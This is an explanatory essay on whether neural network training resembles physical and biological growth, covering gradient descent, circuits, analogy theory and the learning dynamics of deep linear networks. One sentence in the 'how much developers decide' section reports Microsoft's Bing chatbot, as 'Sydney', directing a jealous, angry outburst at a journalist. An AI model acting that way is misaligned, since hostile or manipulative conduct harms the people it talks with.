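# Neural network training compared with physical and biological growth

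## What training does and what an analogy must show

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Most image recognisers and chatbots are networks of this kind. Engineers start with random weights and run a procedure called training, which adjusts them step by step to reduce a measured error on data. Because this procedure, rather than an engineer, works out the final weights, researchers often say that networks are grown rather than built. They have also compared training with processes in physics and biology, including phase transitions and the development of an embryo. To judge these comparisons, we need to know what training does and what an analogy has to show.

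### Layers, loss and gradient descent

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a unit with ReLU receives the numbers 1 and 2, with weights 0.5 and −0.3. The sum is −0.1, so the unit's output, or activation, is 0. If the second weight were −0.2, the sum would be 0.1, and the unit would pass 0.1 to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

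The number of weights stays fixed during ordinary training and can be very large. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, spread over roughly 10 million units according to Douglas Orr's essay *A Neural Network*.

Training needs a single number for how badly the network is doing, and this is the loss. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss might be the squared difference between the prediction and the correct value. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

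new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks.

The smallest case has one weight, one input and no nonlinear function, so the output is the weight times the input. If the only training example has input 2 and correct output 6, the right weight is 3. Suppose the random starting weight is 1. The output is then 2, the error is 2 − 6 = −4, and the loss, which is the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × input × error = 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. Because the slope is negative, raising the weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. Each further step repeats this calculation with the new weight.

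| Updates so far | Weight | Output | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 | −16.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 5.76 | −9.60 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

Each step here leaves 60% of the remaining distance to 3. A larger learning rate is not always faster. At 0.3, the first step would move the weight from 1 to 5.8, further from 3, and every later step would move it further still.

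The rule is the same with billions of weights, but the slope for one weight depends on the values of others. If two weights act in sequence, so that the output is the input times both of them, the slope for the first weight contains the second as a factor. While the second is close to zero, the first barely changes. Calculating the slopes from the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates them from a small batch of examples.

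The weights start at random values so that units in the same layer can develop differently. Two units in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical updates and remain copies of each other throughout training.

### What the developer chooses

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four components that characterise a deep learning system, and the developer specifies all of them:

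- the architecture, meaning how many layers there are and how they connect;
- the data;
- the task, which the loss expresses as a number;
- the learning rule, which includes the distribution of the random starting weights and settings such as the learning rate.

The final weights follow from the developer's choices. Rerunning the program with the same seed, the number that fixes its randomness, gives the same weights, apart from small differences in hardware rounding. But no one decided that a given weight should be 0.013, and usually no one could say what would go wrong if it were 0.2. A developer who dislikes the result will normally change one of their original choices and train again.

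Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and slope at every step of training, which is far more than most sciences can record about their objects. They argue that training is still hard to understand because its known ingredients interact nonlinearly, across a huge number of dimensions, on data that nobody has managed to characterise simply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a similar problem with the finished network. No human designed how it performs its task, so knowing all the weights does not amount to knowing how it works. They compare this to a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of a body but still has to explain the organism.

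### Features, circuits and interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what trained networks represent and compute internally. In this field, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

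*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) illustrates features and circuits with InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One unit in its later-middle layers responds to cars. The researchers followed the weights leading into this unit and found that window features excite it when they occur at the top of the image patch it covers, and wheel features excite it at the bottom. The window, wheel and car features, together with the weights that join them, form a circuit.

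The developers of InceptionV1 did not specify any of these parts. They trained the network to label images, and the loss contained no term for wheels. The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* makes the same observation about a family of units that respond to curved edges, each at its own angle. As a demanding test of their account, Olah and colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the trained one. So people can sometimes write such a mechanism, at least after training has produced one for them to study.

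In the layer after the car unit, however, the network has no dedicated unit for cars. It spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations. Olah and colleagues presented their general claims about features and circuits as speculative, and most of their worked examples came from this one model. Five years later, Ayonrinde and Jaburi took it as given that features generally do not coincide with single units or weights. Researchers have to propose features and then look for evidence of them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

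### What an analogy is

The word "neural" also comes from an analogy. Weights correspond loosely to the synapses between brain cells, and a unit's activation to a cell's firing rate. *A Neural Network* credits this comparison with inspiring much early work, but warns that current methods do not try to copy the brain and that most recent improvements did not come from making units more lifelike. Orr advises thinking of a network first as a chain of mathematical functions. Like many analogies, this one has been productive in some respects and misleading in others, and philosophers of science have terms for distinguishing them.

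Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes it as a mapping from a source, the better-known system, to a target, the system under study. Many items in both systems may have no counterpart in the other.

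In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the contents of an analogy into three groups. The positive analogy is everything known to match, the negative analogy is everything known to differ, and the neutral analogy is everything not yet known to do either. Norton notes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the first two terms come from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The neutral group is what makes an analogy worth drawing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* gives the example of a scale model of an aeroplane. The model has the same ratio of wing to tail as the real aeroplane but, unlike it, is made of wood, and engineers put it in a wind tunnel to learn about properties they are unsure of.

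In an analogy with water waves as the source and sound as the target, the positive analogy is what the two share. Both spread outwards from a disturbance, bounce off obstacles, and carry energy a long way while the water or air stays roughly where it was. The negative analogy includes the direction of spread, since ripples on a pond spread only across the surface, while sound also travels upwards. Water also moves in rough circles as a wave passes, whereas air moves back and forth along the line of travel. The speed of a water wave depends on its wavelength and on the depth, as the lecture handout *Waves* sets out, while high and low notes cross a concert hall at practically the same speed. A ship sailing into the waves meets them more often than a ship at anchor, and around 1840 the neutral analogy included the open question of whether motion changes the pitch of a sound in the same way.

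A long list of matches does not settle a question like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats a deliberately silly example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments are too, because the shared logical properties have no bearing on grouping. Hesse therefore required a causal link, within the source, between the matching properties and the property to be carried over. She also required that no essential property of the source be known to be missing from the target.

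Her critics find these conditions too strict in some cases, since they would rule out analogies in mathematics, which has no causal relations. A causal link can also be present when the conclusion is false, as in Norton's example of light. Water waves and sound both need a medium, and the medium is causally involved in the wave motion, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light, being a wave, must also have a medium. They called it the ether, and physicists largely abandoned the idea after Einstein introduced relativity. Norton concludes that no general form of argument separates good analogies from bad ones. An inference is justified by some particular fact about the two systems, which researchers have to establish by investigation. This seems the right standard for comparisons between training and growth. A resemblance can justify running an experiment on a network, but researchers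 still need the experiment to find out whether the inference holds.

### Four levels

An analogy can be graded by how far it has been developed, separately from what it contains. Four levels are enough: shared vocabulary, a useful hint, a shared equation and a tested prediction.

At the level of shared vocabulary, one field borrows only another's words. For example, someone who writes of "a ripple of applause" is not making a claim about acoustics.

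A useful hint suggests something to try. In *On Architecture*, a Roman treatise of the first century BC, Vitruvius compared the voice to the rings that spread when a stone falls into still water, though he noted that the voice also rises. From the comparison he drew the rule that a straight line from a theatre's lowest seat to its highest should touch the edge of every row, so that nothing blocks the rising voice. He was not quite right that the voice is a flowing breath of air, but the rule did not depend on correct physics. Hints can also mislead for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched the light they emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation of those frequencies.

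A shared equation is a stronger tie. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whom Howard (2012), in *Maxwell, Hertz, and Boltzmann on Models*, quotes, defined a physical analogy as a "partial similarity between the laws of one science and those of another". For small disturbances travelling along a line, sound and some water waves obey the same law:

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the air pressure above or below normal, or the height of the water above or below its resting level, and c is the speed of the wave. In words, the more sharply the disturbance curves at some point, the faster its motion there changes. In air c is about 340 metres per second. In water it is the square root of gravitational acceleration times depth, or about 3 metres per second where the water is one metre deep. Any solution worked out for one system carries over to the other with a change of c. But the similarity is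 only partial, as in Maxwell's definition, because the equation holds for water only when the waves are much longer than the water is deep. It doesn't describe ripples on a deep pond, whose speed varies with wavelength. The first thing to check about a shared equation is therefore whether the target meets the conditions under which it holds.

An analogy reaches the level of tested prediction when someone uses the source to derive a new claim about the target and then checks it. Galileo Unbound's *A Commotion in the Stars* relates how, in 1842, the Austrian physicist Christian Doppler reasoned from a ship among ocean waves to the frequency of light waves arriving at the eye. The same reasoning applies to sound. If an instrument playing a note of frequency f approaches at speed v, a listener standing still should hear the frequency f / (1 − v/c), where c is the speed of sound. A half-tone is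 a rise of about 6%, which corresponds to a speed of about 19 metres per second, within reach of an early railway. In June 1845 the Dutch scientist Christophorus Buys Ballot tested the prediction by putting trumpeters on a train. Physics Today's *The fall and rise of the Doppler effect* reports that musicians beside the track heard the note a half-tone high as the train approached and a half-tone low as it moved away.

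The last two levels do not have to come in this order. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that it would also relieve pain as morphine does, and trials in animals and then in humans confirmed this. He used no equations, so analogies from biology can receive the highest grade without mathematics.

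The grade applies to a particular claim, not to the whole comparison. Buys Ballot's result confirmed Doppler's prediction for sound, but he still refused to believe that light could change colour in the same way. Astronomers later measured the shift in the spectra of stars, so the comparison between water and light was right on that point, though it also led physicists to the mistaken idea of the ether.

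## The claim that neural networks are grown rather than built

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei credits the saying that neural networks are grown rather than built to Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In* and his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic. Olah said in a 2024 interview, included in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them". He compares the architecture to a scaffold that circuits grow on, and the loss to the light they grow towards. Developers create both, and end up with something like an organism, which they then have to study.

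Amodei compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener chooses the species and provides water, sunlight and perhaps a trellis, and these roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Similarly, he writes in a footnote, a developer chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the network's mechanisms emerge from these. He doesn't match each gardening choice to a training choice, and it would be hard to do so. Light stands for the loss in Olah's version of the analogy, but it could as easily stand for the data. The two processes are alike in that someone outside sets the conditions, and a structure that nobody designed forms within them.

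Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute titled the second chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they contrast handcrafted software with modern AI, which they say violates assumptions people usually make about human inventions. In a separate step, the book uses the claim to argue about what goals AI systems will have.

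Two of Anthropic's interpretability researchers make the claim more cautiously. Emmanuel Ameisen, in O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, calls language models "almost grown", and Josh Batson used nearly the same words in an interview with Lawfare. Batson contrasts the models with ordinary software, where an engineer wrote every line and anyone who wants to know why the program did something can step through the code to see which line ran.

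All these versions rest on roughly the same argument:

- Developers set the conditions of training, not the mechanisms inside the network.
- In practice, nobody can work out the mechanisms from the conditions.
- Researchers therefore have to find the mechanisms by observing the trained network.

### How much developers decide

The statement about conditions is right about InceptionV1's wheel and curve detectors, because no developer asked for either. But developers can also build mechanisms into an architecture. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it uses the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, and a curve detector that works in the top left corner also works in the bottom right. The developers wrote the rule that copies the detector across the image, although training produced the detector itself.

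Someone could also fairly object that training looks more like engineering than gardening, because developers intervene a great deal. They select and filter data, reward the answers they prefer and retrain a model when it misbehaves. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that the most capable systems learn from text that encodes human values and ways of thinking. She also notes that correction has worked well. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the persona "Sydney", directed a jealous, angry outburst at a journalist. By the time of her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such outbursts were extremely rare.

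The usual reply is that these interventions specify behaviour and leave the mechanism to training. Ameisen gives the example of chatbots, which developers train not to invent facts about people they have no information on. When his team looked inside the Claude model, they found units that by default push it towards saying it doesn't know. A famous name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other units that switch this default off. An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers forced the "famous person" units on for someone who wasn't famous, the model answered anyway. They also found these units wrongly active in some cases where Claude had made up facts without any interference. The developers had wanted a model that admits ignorance, but they hadn't asked for a default with an override, and they learned about it and one way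 it fails only by looking inside the model.

The same division appears when developers fix faults. A programmer who finds that a variable has the wrong starting value can change the line that sets it. Ameisen says that even if his team knew exactly what was wrong with a model, they would have to retrain it on different examples. He compares this to examining a child's brain and then being able to change only the school curriculum.

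This describes current practice, however, and there are exceptions. Anthropic's researchers once amplified a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Amodei recalls that the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This was a demonstration rather than a repair, but the researchers changed a mechanism rather than the data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is developing ways to edit networks feature by feature, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. If such methods become routine, developers will set more of the mechanisms themselves, and "grown" will be a less accurate description.

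### Explicit equations and unforeseen mechanisms

The mechanism that training produces can sometimes be predicted. If a network has one weight and must turn an input of 2 into 6, that weight will end up near 3. With two weights in sequence, the result is harder to predict. The pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 1.5, and infinitely many others all give the right output, and the random starting weights determine which pair gradient descent reaches. So the claim that networks are grown has to be about large networks trained on complicated data, not about training as such.

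Simon and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty for the comparison with plants. For most complex systems, scientists have to infer the governing equations from observation. Deep learning developers have the equations from the start because they wrote the rule that updates the weights. No botanist has an exact rule for how a vine will grow in the next hour, or can record the state of every cell in it. Simon and colleagues conclude that neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are opaque.

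They are right about this, and it is a major difference between networks and plants. It also makes "black box" a poor name for a trained network, since anyone who has the weights can look at all of them. But it doesn't refute the claim that nobody can foresee the mechanisms, because explicit rules can have consequences that people discover only by running them.

Amodei's footnote mentions cellular automata, which show this clearly. In the best known one, the Game of Life, each square of a grid is either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other squares turn off or stay off. These are the only rules, yet one pattern of five squares, called the glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps, and so travels across the grid indefinitely. People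 found the glider by running the game and watching it.

A developer can, in a sense, derive the final weights by rerunning the training program, but this doesn't explain what the weights do. In *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, Sean Goedecke compares a full list of the interactions between weights to a list of the billion neurons that fired when a person made a decision.

Complete access makes neural networks easier to understand than biological systems. *The Story So Far*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes language models as "grown, not built" but argues that this access should make reverse engineering possible. Amodei encourages neuroscientists to move into interpretability because data is far easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains.

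How much the conditions leave open also depends on what someone wants to predict. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to describe mostly coarse statistics, as the physics of gases does. A developer might then be able to predict the loss from the conditions without knowing which features will form. Features are partly predictable too. Olah says that you will find curve detectors in every vision model you look at, so the next one will very likely have them. That prediction is based on observations of other networks, and nobody derived it from the architecture and the data.

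Amodei goes further and calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". This seems too strong. Simon and colleagues note that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it, and brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. Amodei has a point if he means machines, because the builder of a steam engine knew what each valve was for. Brewing, which involves growing yeast, is the closer precedent.

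### Whether growth is what makes networks hard to read

If nobody can deduce the mechanisms, researchers have to look for them. Ameisen says his team watches which parts of a model respond in different contexts, guesses what one part does, then switches that part off to see whether the behaviour stops. He says this is how one would study a mouse, not how one would normally analyse a program. Olah argues that researchers should not assume what a network contains, because gradient descent finds better solutions than people do, and people train networks because they couldn't write the solutions themselves.

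Here, describing neural networks as grown is a useful hint about how to study them. Studying them this way has produced results such as the circuit for famous names, but the description doesn't predict any particular result.

People often also conclude that networks are hard to read because they are grown, and that a designed system would be easier. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this with a small hand-designed model. In the model, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The model looks easy to understand when drawn as labelled boxes with arrows, but its calculations don't depend on the labels. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. If the labels were replaced with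 random strings, a reader would have to work out what each box stands for, which is the problem that interpretability researchers have with the units of a neural network. The labels can also be wrong, since writing "tree" on a box doesn't ensure that the box tracks trees.

A commenter on the post agrees with the point but thinks the title overstates it, because a model's size affects how easy it is to interpret. If a designed model needs 5 unlabelled numbers for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the designed model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable in practice. Another commenter doubts that designed models would stay small, arguing that they have far fewer parameters only when somebody already understands the process well enough to simplify it, or when the data is so noisy that a simple model is as good as any.

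The designer of the sprinkler model had a purpose in mind for each box, so a reader who has the labels starts with a hypothesis to check. InceptionV1's units give the reader no such starting point, because nobody chose a purpose for each one. But a model with a billion unlabelled boxes inferred from data would be no easier to interpret than a neural network.

Some evidence also suggests that grown networks can be easy to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, which he and Olah studied for *Zoom In*. When they first examined its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the units. Later architectures made ordinary changes to help deep layers learn. With these changes and the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. He now thinks that superposition was the wrong explanation for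 units like the one that responds to both cats and cars. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and it contradicts a view that much of the field has held for years. But if the result stands, developers can make a network much more readable by changing the conditions in which it grows, without writing any of its mechanisms.

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, attribute the illegibility of neural networks to their lack of the organisation that living things have, which means that networks are not enough like grown things. They call the structure that networks learn completely incomprehensible, whereas organisms are immensely complex but make sense at the right level of abstraction. "Completely incomprehensible" doesn't fit well with the circuits that Olah, Ameisen and Cammarata describe. Still, biologists have explained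 a great deal about organisms, which are grown.

### Growth without new parts

A seedling grows by adding cells. Erden and Faltings describe ordinary training as only adjusting the connections between existing units, so it does not literally grow a network.

Olah's scaffold analogy shows how defenders of the claim understand it. The scaffold is full size from the beginning, and circuits grow on it. A network with random weights has no wheel detector, but after training it has one, made from weights that were already there. Water similarly gains structure when it freezes, without gaining molecules. Training increases the network's organisation, and whether to call that growth is partly a matter of taste.

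Researchers have also made networks that do add parts. Some methods, which go back to around 1990, start with a small network and add a unit whenever the error stops falling. In a neural developmental program, a small network controls how a larger one grows from one or a few units. It uses information available at each unit to determine where to add new ones and how to connect them. Neural cellular automata update a grid of cells, as the Game of Life does, but use a small neural network instead of a fixed rule. Training adjusts this network until a single active cell spreads into a chosen picture. The network's number of weights stays the same while the picture grows.

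Such systems can add parts without having unforeseen mechanisms, because a developer could add units on a fixed schedule and know exactly what each was for. An ordinary language model adds no units, yet researchers are still discovering what its units do. When Olah and Amodei call networks grown, they mean that no one planned the mechanisms.

### Learned, emergent, self-organised and evolved

Several other words compete with "grown", and writers often switch between them. Each requires something different.

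| Word | What it requires | How well ordinary training fits |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | The behaviour comes from examples | Fully; this is the field's standard term |
| Emergent | The finished system has structures that its rules do not mention | Well, for parts such as wheel detectors |
| Self-organised | Order arises from parts that respond to one another, without an overall target | Partly; the weights interact, but one loss steers them all |
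| Evolved | Members of a population vary, and some leave more descendants than others | Poorly; training adjusts a single network |

"Learned" is the safest of these, but weaker than "grown". The network with one weight learns the number 3, and nothing inside it is mysterious afterwards. "Emergent" comes closest, and Amodei uses it to explain what Olah means. However, some researchers reserve it for abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger, and the claim about growth doesn't require suddenness.

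Amodei's footnote lists economies, snowflakes, cellular automata, human evolution and the development of the human brain together. These processes are quite different by the definitions in the table, since a snowflake forms without any target and evolution needs a population. He groups them because we understand all of them in principle but not in detail. That describes how much people know about the processes, and it is also true of the weather, which people don't call grown.

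### Crystals, bonsai and compiled networks

Chip makers grow silicon crystals by dipping a small seed crystal into molten silicon and pulling it slowly upwards while turning it. Atoms from the melt settle into the same arrangement as the seed's. The manufacturer sets only the conditions and doesn't place the atoms, but knows the arrangement in advance and controls the crystal's width through the temperature and pulling speed. The industry itself calls these crystals grown, and they come out to specification. Some things that grow are therefore predictable, unlike plants, whose exact form Amodei says is impossible to predict. "Grown" suggests unpredictability only because people tend to think of plants rather than crystals.

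A bonsai is partly designed and partly grown. The grower prunes and wires the tree for years towards a shape chosen beforehand, but the tissue inside forms as it would in any tree. A commercial chatbot is similar. Its developers wanted a polite and helpful assistant and largely got one, through mechanisms they did not plan. Whether the chatbot is grown or built depends on the level being described, because developers have a fair amount of control over its behaviour but very little over its circuits.

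Olah also uses a comparison from engineering. In an earlier interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he says that people can't write a program to classify images but can write a neural network that creates one. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the weights are like a compiled program. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, which a machine can run. In this comparison, the activations are the computer's memory, and interpretability is the attempt to recover an algorithm from the binary. This is compatible with the comparison to growth up to a point, but a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code.

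Olah's comparison is literally true of some networks, however. Tracr, a compiler made by researchers at Google DeepMind, produces transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. A person writes a short program, such as one that counts how often each letter appears in a word, and Tracr translates it into weights without any training. The programmer knows which part of the network does what, so researchers can use compiled networks to check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer. These programs are tiny compared with what a language model does, and nobody knows how to write the source code for a chatbot. But a compiled transformer is still a neural network, so the claim that networks are grown can apply only to trained ones.

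### Two networks with the same weights

If a company trains a network and someone else types the same weights into an empty network with the same architecture, the two networks will contain the same features and circuits, and any experiment on one would give the same result on the other. So if only the first network is grown, "grown" can't describe anything in the finished network.

"Grown" could describe a network's history, which differs between the trained network and the typed one. But the relevant history is that of the weights, not the machine that holds them. Companies routinely copy trained weights onto new computers, and nobody thinks the copies are no longer grown. If the typist was reading from a printout of the trained network, the typed network is another copy.

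How a network was made is evidence about what it is likely to contain, even if an identical network could be made another way. Olah says that every "natural" network he has seen represents features as directions, with more activation along a direction meaning more of that feature, although someone could write weights by hand that work differently. Someone who knows only that a network was trained can therefore make a reasonable guess about how it represents features.

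A network's training history also explains why it has a particular part. The wheel detector exists because weights that responded to wheels lowered the loss. If the typist had hit keys at random and happened to produce the same weights, the typed network's wheel detector would work just as well, but this explanation of why it exists would be false. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson posed a similar puzzle, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical copy of him. He held that the copy would have no thoughts, because its words had never been connected to things in the world. Other philosophers think the physical match is enough for it to have thoughts. We can predict what either network will do without settling this question, which matters only for statements about what a part is for.

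The remaining possibility is that "grown" describes our knowledge. The copyist who reads from a printout understands the network no better than the company does, and the random typist doesn't understand it at all. A third typist might work out each number by understanding what it should do, as Olah and colleagues did for a curve detector. This typist would know how the network works before running it. All three type the same weights, so neither the weights nor the fact that a person entered them determines what anyone knows about the network.

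The most consistent reading is that "grown" refers to the history of the weights, which people mention because it usually leaves them ignorant of the mechanisms. They could later learn the mechanisms without changing that history. If the third typist explained every number to the company, its network would still be the product of training, but Amodei's description of a structure that is "difficult to understand or explain" would no longer apply.

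## Networks whose learning follows an exact growth equation

Deep linear networks learn according to the same equation that describes a growing population. They have two or more layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. They have little practical use, since the extra layers add nothing to what they can compute, but their training is complicated. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how these networks learn, from the starting weights to the finished network, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

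### The logistic law

Consider again two weights in sequence, p and q, whose product should be s. With very small steps and suitably scaled inputs, gradient descent becomes a pair of equations:

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

The constant τ sets the pace of training and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product a = pq obeys

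τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic law, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed for human populations in 1838. A small population grows in proportion to its size, because more parents have more children, and growth slows as the population nears the limit its environment can support. In the network, a grows in proportion to its size because each weight multiplies the other's slope, and growth slows as a approaches s. A population of zero stays at zero, and so does a, so the starting weights must put a above zero. Birth rate and capacity can vary separately in a population, but in the network s determines both, so a component with a higher ceiling also grows faster.

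A full network has many weights in each layer. Saxe and colleagues used a standard technique, the singular value decomposition, to split the relation between inputs and outputs in the data into components. Each component links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how much of the relation it accounts for. In data about living things, one component might link the difference between animals and plants to moving and having roots. From suitable starting weights, the components don't interact, and each follows its own logistic curve:

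a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

A component with starting value a₀ takes time τ ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s) to reach half strength. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, this is about 1.33 for s = 3 and 3.45 for s = 1.

| Time | Strong component (s = 3) | Weak component (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

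At time 2 the network has almost finished learning the strong component and has barely started on the weak one. How sudden each rise looks depends on the starting value. The weak component here takes about 2.4 units of time to reach 10% of its final strength and another 2.2 to get from 10% to 90%, so its rise does not look sudden. If it started at a millionth instead of a thousandth, it would take 5.8 units to reach 10%, but the rise would still take 2.2. Very small starting weights therefore produce long plateaus with comparatively short rises between them.

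The need for suitable starting weights is a serious restriction, because a developer would have to know the components of the data to set them. The solution also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated. Saxe and colleagues therefore ran simulations from small random weights, with 32 items that each had 1,000 properties. The logistic curves were a reasonable approximation for both a linear network and one with a smooth nonlinear function. Learning happened somewhat later than the equation predicts, partly because components that start at random compete with one another. For linear networks, the comparison with population growth is therefore a tested prediction. Saxe and colleagues warned that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depended on the task.

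### How children and networks separate categories

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as that between animals and plants, before finer ones, such as that between birds and fish. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used the logistic solution to explain why. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties. They generated data by passing properties down a family tree, with a small chance of change along each branch, and calculated that the broader distinctions in such data are stronger, so the network learns them first, each in its own stage.

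The same solution explains some temporary mistakes. Young children sometimes believe things that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. A network trained on a small dataset of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose goes through a period when it separates animals from plants but not yet birds from fish. During this period, its best output for either animal is the average of the two. Only the canary can fly, so the output for "a salmon can fly" rises to about a half, then falls when the network learns the bird–fish component.

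A network with a single layer of weights, by contrast, learns all the components at almost the same time, each smoothly and without a long delay. Saxe and colleagues proved that it never makes these temporary mistakes. Since both networks can compute the same functions, the difference must come from how they learn.

The theory also predicts which categories a network can find in noisy data. Suppose that K items tend to share L properties, and that they are hidden among N items and M properties in total. The category's coherence is

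coherence = signal-to-noise ratio × KL / √(NM)

The signal-to-noise ratio measures how much more often those properties occur inside the category than outside it. If the coherence is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. Results from simulations with different settings all fell on the predicted curve.

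The evidence about children is weaker. Psychologists already knew that broad distinctions come first and that children make such mistakes, so the theory explained these findings rather than predicting them. It also matches them only qualitatively. One new claim was that behaviour should separate categories more sharply than brain activity does, with the strength of each distinction in behaviour being the square of its strength in brain activity. Saxe and colleagues said at publication that nobody had yet tested this relation in detail.

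The theory also doesn't easily explain another finding. People name things most quickly at a middle level, saying "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin", but in the family-tree data the broadest category always has the advantage. Saxe and colleagues produced a middle-level advantage by assuming that the middle categories differ strongly from one another. They also point out that naming experiments usually involve older children and adults, so the two findings may not conflict. The growth equation is best treated as a useful hint about how children learn.

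### Lazy and rich learning

The factor 2a in the logistic law also helps to explain when a network develops internal structure. A training step on one example changes the weights, which also changes the output on other examples. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect. Its value for two inputs x and x′ is a sum over all the weights, where each term is the slope of the output with respect to one weight at x, multiplied by the same slope at x′.

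For two weights p and q in sequence, the kernel is (p² + q²)xx′. When the weights are equal, it becomes 2a times xx′, so under the logistic law a grows at a rate equal to the kernel times the remaining error. Learning accelerates at first because the kernel grows with a.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that with a standard choice of random starting weights, the kernel stops changing as the layers become infinitely wide. If it has a fixed value k, the equation becomes

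τ da/dt = k(s − a)

Each component's error now shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time, as does the temperature difference between a cup of tea and a cool room. Some components can still learn faster than others, but none has a delay before its learning speeds up.

Two weights are enough to show both kinds of learning. Suppose s is 1, p starts at 10 and q starts at 0. Training ends with p at about 10.0005 and q at about 0.1, and the kernel (for inputs of 1) rises only from 100 to 100.02. The output becomes correct although the weights hardly move. If both weights start at about 0.03 instead, both end at 1, and the kernel rises from 0.002 to 2.

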